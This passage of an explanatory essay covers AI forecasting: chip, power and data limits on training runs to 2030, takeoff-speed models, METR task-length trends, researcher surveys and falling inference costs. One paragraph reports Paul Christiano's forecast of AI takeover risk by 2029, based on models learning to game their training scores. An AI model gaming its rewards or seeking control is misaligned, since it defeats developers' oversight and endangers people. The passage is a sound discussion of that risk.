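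Chip supply is a second constraint on training runs. Training runs grow 5-fold a year, but sales of AI computing power grow only 2.5-fold, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, so the share of new chips that the largest run needs doubles every year. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size that Epoch AI's trend implies for 2026, would occupy some 2% of the chips sold in 2025 if it lasted 100 days at a third of peak speed. By about 2032, at these growth rates, the largest run would need every chip sold the year before.

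### Limits around 2030

In August 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
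| Chips | 20 to 400 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing signals through a large network | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

A token is about three-quarters of a word of text, and the data estimate also converts images, sound and video into tokens. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit. If training runs grow 5-fold a year from 10^27 FLOP in 2026, they will reach that size in a little over three years, so on their estimate the trend could last almost to the end of the decade.

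Builders have since shown they can put up a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the capacity of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year, less than half as fast as the computing used in training runs. To keep training runs growing at that rate, developers would have to link several sites or train for longer.

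Memory limits chip production. The 2024 study identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the assembly of processor and memory into one unit) as the bottlenecks, and the shortage of 2026 has made memory far more expensive. Capacity has kept growing so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing alone. Memory and connections have evidently improved faster than arithmetic in newer systems.

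Data looks like the least restrictive limit, but its range of estimates is also the widest, with the highest more than 3,000 times the lowest. Nobody knows how far text written by AI models can replace human text.

### When chips themselves run out

Chip progress may also slow, which would make spending limits matter more. In 2022 Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs for Epoch AI and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of their progress. Assuming that transistors cannot shrink much below the scale of a single silicon atom, they predicted that GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 of 2025 is already at the bottom of that range. Their model counted only 32-bit speed, so it left out the gains from lower precision that have mattered most for AI.

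An estimate based on energy efficiency puts the limit later. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that ordinary silicon technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the processors of the time. That is between seven and eight doublings, which at one every two years would take roughly 15 years, until the late 2030s.

Manufacturers are planning smaller steps than in the past. TSMC says its "A14" generation, planned for 2028, will fit about 20% more transistors per unit of area than its 2-nanometre generation of late 2025. That is 6 to 8% a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has been rising by 40% or more a year. The rest of the improvement has to come from lower numerical precision, larger packages, better designs or thinner profit margins. Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap, which ended at 2028, relied on larger packages, with four big chips joined into one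 unit in 2027.

The only detailed plan that covers the 2030s comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with all the large chipmakers. It lists a new generation every two years until "A2" in 2036. TSMC's A14 is already two years behind imec's schedule. The plan is a research agenda, much like the old industry roadmap that scheduled 53 GHz processors for 2018.

### Forecasts that still start from computing

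Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, extended her model in 2023. He added a feedback loop in which AI that can do some research speeds up the development of better AI. His original version put full automation of the economy at around 2040. John Crox changed two inputs and reran it in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
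| Original | about 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's measured growth | late 2034 |
| With a higher estimate of what AI could already do | 2032 |
| With both | late 2028 |

The second change matters most and has the weakest support. Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure he admits is hard to ground in evidence. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more adjusted computing. Starting from 2.5% lowers the computing required for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

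Crox then manually slowed the growth in his forecast because he expected that companies would soon each need close to $1 trillion to train and serve new models. His final estimates were 2026 in the aggressive case, 2027 or 2028 in the central case, and 2035 in the conservative case, with an average of 2030. The aggressive case has already failed. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

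### Forecasts that do without it

Many current forecasters measure AI's abilities directly. The evaluation group METR records how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an estimate that AI could seriously speed up its own development once the length reached a few weeks to a few months of work. In February 2026 it was approaching one working day. If the length kept doubling every seven months, it would reach three weeks in mid-2028 and three months in mid-2029.

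This forecast uses the usual date formula with task length in place of MIPS. Task length is closer to what people want to know, since it measures what machines do and requires no estimate of the brain's computing power. But the forecast rests on a few years of data, and its threshold of "weeks to months" is as much a guess as 10^14 was.

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in "Research acceleration" that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target is evidence of the company's plans and, to some extent, of what its staff think possible. It is also advertising, and OpenAI will judge whether it has met the target.

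Paul Christiano, who had defended a charitable reading of Moravec in 2021, gave a much darker forecast at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", or before the end of 2029. He reasoned that companies train AI models by rewarding high scores, and that models are learning to game the scoring. He did not tie the date to an amount of computing power, so nobody can use chip prices to check whether the forecast is on track.

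Surveys of researchers have moved more slowly. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In late 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the forecast from 2,778 researchers was 2047. The same survey asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, and the forecast was 2116. Because the answers depend so heavily on wording, they are weak evidence for any particular year.

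Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey. Researchers had expected AI to match people at telephone banking by 2022 and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023, but according to the article, it had not yet done either. Errors of a few years on tasks like these are no worse than Kurzweil's.

### The price of a given score

The fastest trend now cited is in the cost of using AI, rather than in chips or training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a new OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another did as well for 0.04 cents. This 750-fold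 drop is nearly 100-fold a year, which is faster than the average.

Hardware accounts for little of this. Chips provide 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, which leaves nearly a 9-fold annual gain to explain. Developers get it by making smaller models do what larger ones did, using fewer tokens per answer and running models at lower precision. Competition also pushes the price closer to what the computing costs, a reduction that companies can make only once.

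Tracking the cost of a fixed test score also exaggerates the fall in AI costs, because developers know the test and can prepare later models for it, and because the easy savings come early. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the AI data begin only in 2023, and that the data for computing, whose cost Roodman and Bye say fell a sixth as fast, end in 2001.

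Other estimates also show a decline but differ widely on its rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a drop of roughly 64-fold a year for programming.

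These rates can be used to predict how soon other people will be able to afford a new capability, but not when it will first appear, because they start only once some model has reached the score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best freely available models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.
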